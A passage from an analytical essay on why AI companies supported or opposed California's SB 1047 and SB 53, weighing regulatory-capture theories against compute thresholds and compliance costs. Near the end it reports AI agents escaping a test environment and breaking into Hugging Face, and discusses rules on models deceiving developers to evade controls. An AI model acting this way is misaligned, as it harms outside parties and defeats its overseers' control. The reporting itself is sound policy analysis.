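This motive differs from the one in the peer version of the thesis. In the earlier example of two equal firms, firm 1 gained from a costly rule because it took sales from firm 2. Here the rule raises both companies' costs by 2, and A and B gain equally. A company with this motive wants the rule to bind its competitors effectively but has no reason to make their compliance expensive, so it should accept amendments that save everybody money. It also benefits from the rule only if the danger is real, or at least real enough to anger the public. A company trying to raise its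 rivals' costs can profit from a rule against an imaginary danger, and it should resist amendments that make compliance cheaper for them.

Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 fits the prisoner's dilemma better on this point. One change it requested in 2024 was to remove the duty on cloud providers to identify large customers. That duty would have fallen on Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and hardly at all on Anthropic. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would not have asked for this change. But Google and Amazon were also investors in Anthropic and sold it computing power, so Anthropic might have ended up paying part of the cost, which weakens this evidence.

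The prisoner's dilemma alone doesn't explain why Google, Meta and OpenAI didn't welcome a binding rule, as they should have if the numbers in the table were right for everyone. They may have expected less damage. If a company thinks each missing program costs it only 0.5, it expects to earn 9 when both companies cut and 8 when both spend, so it prefers no law. Here, a company wants the law only if it puts the damage above 1. The argument about unstable spending therefore can't replace the belief explanation, but it does explain why a company that already takes the danger seriously would want a law as well as its own policy.

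It also doesn't explain why Anthropic preferred SB 53 to SB 1047. SB 53's fines are small and companies can easily revise their frameworks, so the penalty in the table would be close to zero unless customers, staff or the public punish a company for backing down. SB 1047's duty of care and uncapped damages would have been much better at stopping competitors from cutting corners. A company worried mainly about that should have pushed harder for SB 1047.

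### Anthropic drops its own pledge

Anthropic's own safety policy later illustrated the problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

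Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A is in this position in the bottom right of the table, where B has cut and A would only be worse off if it spent alone.

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
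- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers the case Anthropic says it fears, in which competitors are close behind and less careful. In that case Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, carry out some security and monitoring projects, and publish reports on its models' risks, but it doesn't promise to stop.

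The revision weakens the peer version of the thesis, because the most plausible charge against Anthropic depended on it keeping its own safety program whatever happened. Anthropic has now said that it won't maintain the most expensive parts on its own. That fits the prisoner's dilemma much better than it fits a company with a permanent cost it wants rivals to share.

There are several reasons to be careful with this evidence. The pledge was never as firm as many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the original policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and that the second version widened this exception. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Competition also wasn't the only reason for the change.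 Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger line. It also cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

A less generous reading is that Anthropic weakened its commitment to safety as soon as keeping it might become expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments. He also quoted a Wall Street Journal headline that Anthropic "Dials Back" its safety commitments, the same verb the company had used five months earlier to warn about its industry. Both readings can be partly right, because the prisoner's dilemma predicts that even sincere companies will back down.

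The revision also hurt Anthropic's reputation, as Williams and Freund mention. A company that put its image first could have kept the pledge and used the exception if it ever needed to. Williams and Freund thought that would be worse because it would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its models' risks. They came to think it was better to be honest that the company was unlikely to keep the promise.

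SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge, because the scaling policy is voluntary and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, the law would have let Anthropic remove it with an explanation. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would let developers compete without pressure to cut back, but it became the first prominent developer to cut back on a promise after the law took effect.

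If Anthropic believes its own argument, it should want something much stronger than SB 53. Version 3.0 says the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. A footnote adds that these bodies should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which fits poorly with the entrant version of the thesis. A skeptic could answer that such bodies would resemble the licensing agency Sam Altman once proposed, and that an established company could expect to satisfy them. Williams and Freund, by contrast, criticized Anthropic because they thought its efforts to win stronger regulation lagged behind what its own reasoning called for.

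Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. But Google opposed SB 1047 and took no registered position on SB 53. Its executives may have had a different rule in mind, but their remarks were a poor predictor of the company's positions on these bills.

The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after version 3.0, made between April and July.

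### Musk's endorsement

On August 26, 2024, Musk posted that the decision was "a tough call" and would "make some people upset", but that "all things considered" California should probably pass SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and compared it to the rules for "any product/technology" that might endanger people (The Hill, *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation*). He also said he was "just being consistent" (Business Insider, *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill*, 2024).

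The 20 years are his own count, but his public calls for regulation go back to at least 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI needed some regulatory oversight. In 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster instead of afterward. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, though he had incorporated xAI earlier that month. His business decisions have therefore not always matched his warnings, but he was asking for regulation years before he had an AI company whose rivals it might hurt.

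Musk had no political reason to do Wiener a favor. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* noted that he supported SB 1047 even though he had publicly insulted Wiener, its author.

He did have a quarrel with OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 and whose board he had left in 2018. He sued it in February 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit. He dropped the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in early August. Three weeks later he endorsed SB 1047, which OpenAI had just opposed.

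A grudge could lead an owner to support a rule that lowers his own profit. In the earlier two-firm example, a rule that added 5 to firm 1's unit cost and 8 to firm 2's lowered firm 1's profit by about 40 and firm 2's by about 207. An owner of firm 1 who cared only about its profit would oppose that rule. One who valued each dollar his rival lost at 20 cents would count the rival's loss as worth about 41 and would support the rule, but only barely. But Musk's post doesn't mention OpenAI, and its timing has a simpler explanation. The bill was days from its final votes, and many people were taking positions on it.

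Dan Hendrycks is another link between Musk and the bill. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, and he had advised xAI on safety since its launch in 2023 for a one-dollar salary and no shares. Musk therefore had access to someone who knew the bill well and wanted it to pass, though whether Hendrycks persuaded him is not public. Hendrycks's lack of shares and the absence of any provision favoring xAI make it less likely that the company influenced the bill for its own benefit.

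### What xAI stood to gain

The bill would have covered xAI. According to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024), Musk's pledge to leave California would not have exempted the company. In early September, a week after his post, Musk announced that xAI had switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee. At full theoretical speed, that cluster could reach the bill's computing threshold in about twelve days.

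In August 2024 xAI was behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a trailing company can sometimes gain from a rule that slows the leaders. The threat of injunctions and damages would have mattered more to OpenAI and Google than to xAI, which had little revenue to lose.

But even if the bill had hurt a rival more than xAI, xAI would probably still have lost overall because its own costs would have been too high. It didn't publish even a draft safety framework until February 2025, many months after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs, so it had more to build. It had also released the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, and the bill would have made it riskier to do the same with a covered model. If the peer version explained the companies' positions, xAI should have opposed the bill alongside Meta, or kept quiet.

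Musk's support is better evidence of belief in the bill than Anthropic's, because he had less to gain. It also took less effort, since he wrote a post and, as far as the public record shows, his company did not lobby for the bill.

xAI's later conduct makes the belief look narrower. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its main competitors usually published at launch, and SB 53 would soon require a transparency report for each new frontier model. The company had registered no position on that bill by September. On December 29, 2025, it sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. Like its later suit against Colorado's law on discrimination, this one left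 SB 53 alone.

Someone who wants the state to prevent catastrophes could consistently object to both laws xAI challenged, since neither concerns catastrophic risk. The suits are harder to reconcile with Musk's comparison to "any product", because regulators routinely require food and drug makers to disclose what their products contain. His record suggests that he favored rules against disaster in 2024 and that his company resisted rules about its business. It doesn't show whether he would have supported SB 1047 a year or two later, when xAI had more to lose.

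### The employees' statement

On September 9, 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all companies the bill would have covered, supported it in a joint statement. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers, while Tech.co counted 113. The signers warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place.

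Signers from OpenAI, Google and Meta contradicted their employers, and many of them probably owned shares or options. That makes the statement fairly good evidence that people who understood the technology believed in the danger. But signing put little of their money at risk. An employee who held $2 million in stock and expected the bill to reduce its value by 1 percent would expect to lose $20,000 if it became law. If her signature raised the chance of Newsom signing by a tenth of a percentage point, it cost her $20 on average. The main risk was annoying her managers, which was serious for current employees and slight for people who had already left.

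Signers who worked at Anthropic ran less of that risk because their employer had already leaned toward the bill, and they would have gained as shareholders if it gave Anthropic an advantage. Their signatures are therefore the weakest evidence that signers acted on belief rather than company interest. Listed affiliations can also be misleading. Axios listed Jan Leike as a former OpenAI leader, but by September 2024 he had been at Anthropic for several months. The signers also had a small personal stake in the bill, since it would have protected employees who reported dangers.

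The signers' use of the word "feasible" is useful evidence on cost. Meta had complained that the bill required testing standards that did not exist, and some of the signers knew from experience what such testing involved. Most of them had no special knowledge of what lawsuits or audits would cost, which was what the companies seemed to fear most. An exception was Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, who was in a better position than almost anybody to judge the bill's legal risks to that company. His signature suggests that Musk's post wasn't simply a whim that his company's lawyers would have talked him out of.

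The statement can't show what most employees thought, because the signers were self-selected and nobody polled the rest. It also doesn't show why any company took its position. It makes the belief explanation a little harder to use, because if worried employees worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as at Anthropic, their worry can't explain why Anthropic's position differed from the others'. The difference had to come from the people who decided each company's position, or from what the bill would have cost the companies.

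## Which firms the bills covered and what compliance cost

The version of the theory in which the rivals are new entrants works only if small companies have to pay to comply. When Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, no known model was large enough for the bill to cover. xAI crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations in February 2025, and Anthropic probably crossed it a few months later. Forecasters expect dozens more models to cross it, some from start-ups, but few of those start-ups would probably pay much to comply with either bill.

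### Models above the threshold

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1047 dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Later estimates support this. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 33 models up to the middle of 2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch gives only two of them an estimate above that threshold: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26.

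Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Where it can, Epoch calculates the figure from the chips used and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise it infers the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried the second method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch has high confidence in its figure for Grok 3 but calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and thinks the true number is between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. So Anthropic, the company that critics most often accused of writing rules for others, may have been below the threshold when it released that model.

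| Year | Models publicly estimated to be above 10^26 operations | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | None |
| 2025 | Grok 3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4 | xAI and possibly Anthropic |
| 2026 | Unclear. In September, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run | At least xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, judging partly by the companies' own conduct |

The entry for 2026 is vague because the public data are poor. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 operations and says the compute used for top language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5×10^27 operations, but no developer has released enough information to confirm such a run. The legal publisher JD Supra noted that few companies had disclosed crossing the threshold. The table includes OpenAI because the company has published a safety framework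 to meet regulators' requirements and says it complies with California's law.

The 2025 count probably understates the number of companies SB 53 covers. The law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for initial training. GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at 6.4×10^25 operations, would have crossed the threshold if OpenAI had used another 3.6×10^25 to refine it. Epoch gives no figure for several reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. SB 53 also covers a developer once it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the model.

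But the largest developers may have been slower to cross the threshold than most people expected. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies put a lot of computing power into experiments and more efficient methods. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

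xAI, the first company known to cross the threshold, was less than two years old at the time. This supports critics of SB 1047, because the bill would have given xAI the same duties as Google when xAI had little revenue. But xAI had already bought 100,000 advanced chips, so it could easily have afforded lawyers and auditors. SB 53 would probably have put xAI in the heavier tier anyway, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies and xAI bought the social network X in March 2025.

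### How many more will cross

Two groups published forecasts in the spring of 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from the total computing available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training computing among models of different sizes in the proportions they saw between 2017 and 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of it. Kumar was at the University of Edinburgh and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

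Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead based its projections on company investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and the number that come close to the largest. In the table below, Epoch's range comes from a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario, and Kumar and Manning's is a 90 percent interval.

| Date | Kumar and Manning: total models above 10^26 | Epoch AI: total models above 10^26 |
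|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | Not stated |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | Not stated |
| Start of 2030 | Not forecast | 235 (61 to 528) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, their ranges contained the true number of models every time. But outsiders can identify only two or three models for 2025, which is at or below the bottom of the forecast range. I suspect that the forecasts were high and that companies kept some large models' sizes secret. Epoch AI's projection that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 was also slightly too early.

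These forecasts are of models, but the bills regulate companies. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the same ratio held at the higher threshold, the 24 models Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about 9 companies, and the 81 they forecast for the end of 2028 would come from about 30. The estimate of 30 is probably too high, because a company that has crossed the threshold tends to release more models over time.

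Epoch's list also allows a rough test of the claim by Jaikumar Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz that growth in computing would soon bring start-ups under the law. OpenAI passed 10^25 operations with GPT-4 in 2023, and eleven other developers followed within about two years. Most were rich, such as Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. But Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu were start-ups that probably had much less than $500 million in annual revenue. If the 10^26 threshold follows the same pattern, a few start-ups will cross it by 2027, so Ramaswamy was right about the direction of the trend.

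A start-up's obligations after crossing the threshold depend on the bill. To cross SB 1047's threshold, a training run also had to cost more than $100 million, which was close to the price of 10^26 operations at the time. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed and a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

Kumar and Manning's forecast can give a rough idea of how many models the cost test would exempt as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2025 and that the price halves every two years. In 2028, $100 million would buy about 2.8×10^26 operations, and SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than that. Kumar and Manning's median figures imply 34 new models above 10^26 that year and 17 above 10^27, so about 25 would be above 2.8×10^26. The same calculation for each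 year leaves about 60 of the 81 models covered by the end of 2028. The cost test would have exempted the cheapest quarter or so of the models, which small companies are most likely to build.

SB 53 has no cost test, so all 81 would count. The table shows what three hypothetical companies would owe after the price of computing has fallen.

| Company | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $60 million on a run just above 10^26 operations and earns $20 million a year | Nothing | Short transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
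| Spends $150 million on a larger run and earns $20 million a year | The full duties, including an annual audit | The same light duties |
| Spends $150 million on a larger run and earns $600 million a year | The full duties, including an annual audit | The heavier duties, including a safety framework |

The second company is the only one that fits the entrant version of the thesis well, and only under SB 1047.

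Kumar and Manning caution that a law could cover fewer or more models than they forecast. A government may not regulate models that companies train and sell only abroad, and 5 of the 12 developers on Epoch's list are based outside the United States. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which a law may cover.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that includes only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a small company would be covered only if it kept pace with the leaders. The Legislature could have chosen such a rule to protect start-ups permanently.

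### Capable rivals below the threshold

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's best at a much lower price. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, and put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million in rented computing. Neither appears on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Although DeepSeek was a serious competitor, its models used too little computing to meet the threshold in either bill and cost far too little to meet the cost test in SB 1047.

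In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave four examples of frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Two of the four probably did not meet the bill's definition, which required more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Epoch estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4×10^25 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

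A threshold based on computing tends to miss rivals that are catching up, because they need less computing than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what worked. A competitor that learns this from the leader can run fewer failed experiments and reach the same result for a fraction of the cost.

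The bills' coverage rules are a bad fit for a company trying to raise its rivals' costs, because they add to the costs of the companies that spend the most and exempt the low-cost imitators most likely to undercut them. DeepSeek therefore gives the leading companies a reason to oppose both bills or to ask for a wider one, as the trade associations did when they cited DeepSeek in objecting to SB 53's revenue threshold.

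A threshold could still hurt a rival by discouraging it from growing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that some observers fear companies will train models just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. This might have happened under SB 1047, because the duties above the threshold were heavy, but it makes little sense under SB 53. A small company that stayed below the compute threshold would be weakening its best model to avoid publishing a short report. A company with revenue of $490 million that turned down 10 percent growth to avoid the heavier tier would lose $49 million in sales, probably far more than it would save.

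SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold may also catch some small companies. The law firm Steptoe warned that a developer's affiliates could include its major investors, whose revenue would then count toward the threshold. A start-up with almost no sales could owe the heavier duties because Google or Amazon had invested in it. But the law defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a minority stake probably would not count. If a court read the definition more broadly, the entrant version of the theory would apply to SB 53 after all, though only to start-ups with very rich backers.

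### What compliance cost

The people who argued about the cost of the bills had obvious interests, and most gave no estimate. In 2024 the Assembly committee wrote that SB 1047 "does not create exorbitant costs for startups", in an analysis defending amendments it had proposed. In 2025 CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, whose members would have to comply, told lawmakers that SB 53 imposed "significant costs" on responsible developers. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, but the committee's reprint of their letter contains no estimate of compliance costs. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill doesn't include one either.

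The state estimated that it would spend about $2 million a year on enforcement, which at least gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer spent five times as much on compliance, or $10 million a year. That is probably too high for SB 53, since a large developer already employs people who test its models and write system cards. It may be closer for SB 1047, which would also have required audits and imposed a legal standard of care.

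The next table compares that $10 million with training budgets. The OpenAI figures are Epoch's estimates, and the two newcomers are hypothetical. The first newcomer spends ten times as much on research computing as on its final training run, as OpenAI did. The second copies known methods and spends only twice as much on research computing as on its final run.

| Developer | Final training runs | $10 million as a share | All research computing | $10 million as a share |
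|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2024 | $500 million | 2% | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Newcomer that explores as much as OpenAI | $100 million | 10% | $1 billion | 1% |
| Newcomer that copies known methods | $100 million | 10% | $200 million | 5% |

These figures support the critics' argument about fixed costs. The same $10 million would take up 5 to 25 times as large a share of the newcomers' budgets as of OpenAI's. The cost would have been significant for a small company that had just crossed SB 1047's threshold but negligible for OpenAI.

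But the cost would probably not have kept the newcomer out, since investors willing to put in $200 million would probably put in $210 million. The cost of competing at the frontier is also rising much faster than any compliance cost. Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and economics who tracks Epoch's data, puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars and found that it costs roughly ten times as much as in 2023 (*The price of the frontier*). If a start-up can't raise the money to compete with OpenAI, the cost of chips is much more likely to be the reason than the cost of a safety protocol.

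Under SB 53 the newcomer's cost falls almost to zero. If its short transparency report and incident-reporting procedure cost $100,000 to prepare, that would be 0.1 percent of a $100 million training run. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay the most relative to its size. If it had to spend the full $10 million, that would be 2 percent of its revenue, a real but manageable expense.

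The June 2024 version of SB 1047 let the Frontier Model Division charge covered companies fees to cover its running costs, so each company's share would have been larger if fewer companies were covered. If the division had cost $10 million a year and two companies had been covered, each might have paid $5 million. Wiener removed the division in August, so the fees explain some of the early opposition but none of OpenAI's, which came later.

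### SB 53 since it took effect

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings says it applies to "only a handful" of companies, and those in the public disputes so far are all large. Epoch could place two companies above the law's computing threshold in 2025, and both had probably passed its revenue threshold by the time the law applied. This is early evidence against the fear that the law would burden start-ups, but it covers less than a year, and a start-up that owed only a short report would attract little attention.

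Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate safety framework for regulators, called the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published it in May 2026, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting. OpenAI promised in the framework to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

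Most of the complaints about compliance have come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that registered support for SB 53 in 2025 and so has an interest in seeing the state enforce it. In February, according to Fortune (2026), the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against dangers such as deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

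In September the Midas Project made a second set of accusations, saying OpenAI had not published the risk ratings it had promised for GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of that model, or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed them under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said had no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the older policy was still the basis of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices lined up with regulation.

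If the Midas Project is right about all three releases and a court imposes the maximum fine once for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million, less than 0.1% of what it spent on research computing in 2024. The fines therefore give a large company little reason to comply, and they are even less likely to change which companies succeed. The dispute also shows that a company can get into trouble by promising more than the law requires. The cheapest response for OpenAI would be to write a vaguer framework, which SB 53 allows.

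California's first major legal action over a frontier developer's safety practices relied on laws older than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. He accused the company of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which does not mention a claim under SB 53. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and that his office counts at least 80 similar incidents. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

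SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" may not have fit the attack on Hugging Face well. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack apparently injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either way about that. In September 2025, Wiener had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, to answer opponents.

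The older laws may also prove more expensive. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants $2,500 for each violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)), so 400 violations would add up to SB 53's maximum fine, and OpenAI has a very large number of users. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The greatest legal burden on a frontier developer in 2026 thus came from laws that apply to any business in California, whatever its size.

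In August, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models getting around a developer's internal controls. One expert told Fortune that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

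The new duties could reasonably be expected to hurt start-ups if they applied to every frontier developer. Monitoring during training costs money before a company has anything to sell, and OpenAI was already building such controls after the attack. If the duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, they would burden OpenAI's large rivals but not start-ups. OpenAI more likely wanted this second arrangement, since its September proposal for national rules exempted start-ups.

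Several developers warned in 2024 that regulation would drive companies out of California, but investors have not acted as if SB 53 did. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. This is weak evidence about the law, because the AI investment boom was large enough to hide the effect of a much more expensive rule. About half the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A market in which two companies attract that much capital is hard for newcomers to enter, but the money was flowing to the leaders well before SB 53 took effect.

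## How well each explanation predicts the stances

None of the five explanations predicts every position that developers took on SB 1047 and SB 53. The entrant version of the theory, in which incumbents want rules that burden newcomers, predicts the positions worst, but the evidence against it is weaker than it looks because both bills spared most small companies. The peer version, in which one large developer wants rules that burden the others, fits SB 1047 better than SB 53. The other three explanations are that companies were avoiding costs of their own, that they preferred federal rules, and that supporters believed the danger was real or wanted a reputation for safety.

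### The explanations and the two bills

In the tables below, "predicted" means an explanation makes a stance more likely than its opposite, "contradicted" means it makes the stance less likely, and "silent" means it gives no strong reason to expect either. The entrant row for SB 1047 is based on the critics' premise that the bill would have burdened newcomers.

| SB 1047 | Google, Meta and OpenAI objected | Anthropic leaned toward the amended bill | Musk endorsed it |
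|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant version | Contradicted: incumbents should welcome a burden on newcomers | Predicted: an established developer should lean this way | Contradicted: xAI was a newcomer |
| Peer version | Predicted: rivals of the best-prepared developer should resist | Predicted: Anthropic already had a safety protocol | Contradicted: xAI had not published even a draft framework |
| Own costs | Predicted: they risked audits, lawsuits and court orders | Contradicted: Anthropic risked the same | Contradicted: so did xAI |
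| Federal preference | Predicted: it was a state bill | Contradicted: Anthropic also saw the case for federal regulation | Silent: Musk didn't say which government should regulate |
| Safety belief or reputation | Silent: a worried company can still dislike a particular bill | Predicted: Anthropic had warned of misuse within one to three years | Predicted: Musk had called for AI regulation since at least 2014 |

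| SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | Google, Meta and OpenAI objected less than in 2024 | Trade associations objected to the exemption for small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant version | Contradicted: the bill spared small rivals, so it gave Anthropic no advantage over them | Contradicted: with small rivals spared, they should have liked this bill less | Predicted: incumbents should want to remove the exemption |
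| Peer version | Predicted: Anthropic already published most of what the bill required | Contradicted: companies that stood to lose from it should have fought it | Silent: the exemption barely affects competition among large developers |
| Own costs | Silent: a low cost explains acceptance but not an endorsement | Predicted: the bill had no audits, no new liability for harm and small fines | Silent: removing the exemption would not have cut large members' costs |
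| Federal preference | Contradicted: Anthropic preferred federal rules but endorsed a state bill | Contradicted: SB 53 was a state bill too | Silent: the same objection would apply to a federal bill |
| Safety belief or reputation | Predicted: both motives favor an endorsement | Silent: it explains support, and they gave little | Silent: the associations also asked for lighter duties |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, OpenAI's request that California accept federal agreements in place of its own rules fits the federal explanation, but Google's and Meta's softer positions don't.

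The own-cost view explains the opponents and safety belief explains the supporters, so together they account for nearly everything in the tables. This is weaker support than it seems, because two explanations can fit almost any result if one applies to whoever supports a bill and the other to whoever opposes it. The tables don't contradict safety belief, partly because it makes no prediction about opponents. Supporting it requires evidence of belief other than the stance itself, such as the safeguards Anthropic added voluntarily in May 2025. The tables also combine belief and reputation, although Anthropic's hedged letter on SB 1047 fits belief better than reputation.

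The peer version has trouble explaining the stances on SB 53. Anthropic could gain only if the bill cost its rivals much more than it cost Anthropic, but those rivals hardly resisted. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 cost them little, in which case Anthropic could not have gained much either.

### How much the opposition proves

People often cite the first cell of the SB 1047 table as proof that the bill was not a scheme to protect large companies. This argument is stronger the less likely those companies would have been to oppose the bill if the entrant version were true.

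Suppose someone considers the entrant version and the own-cost view equally likely before hearing any company's position, and thinks incumbents would oppose the bill with probability 0.2 if the entrant version were right, because they would usually want it to pass, and 0.8 if the own-cost view were right. If the incumbents then oppose the bill, the entrant version's probability falls from 50 percent to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20 percent.

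But the figure of 0.2 assumes that the bill burdened small rivals. If the bill exempts them, the entrant version predicts opposition too. With a 0.8 chance of opposition under both views, the calculation becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4), and the probability stays at 50 percent, so the opposition wouldn't be evidence for one view over the other.

| Assumption | Chance of opposition under the entrant version | Chance under the own-cost view | Entrant version's probability after the opposition |
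|---|---|---|---|
| The bill burdens small rivals | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The bill exempts small rivals | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Each of those is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| The bill burdens small rivals, but half the incumbents that want it oppose it in public | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

All these numbers are invented. But SB 1047's cost thresholds probably put it closer to the second row than to the first, and SB 53 was closer still.

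Neither row supports the critics' claim that the big companies wanted SB 1047 as protection. Either the bill would have protected the companies and they opposed it anyway, or it would not have protected them.

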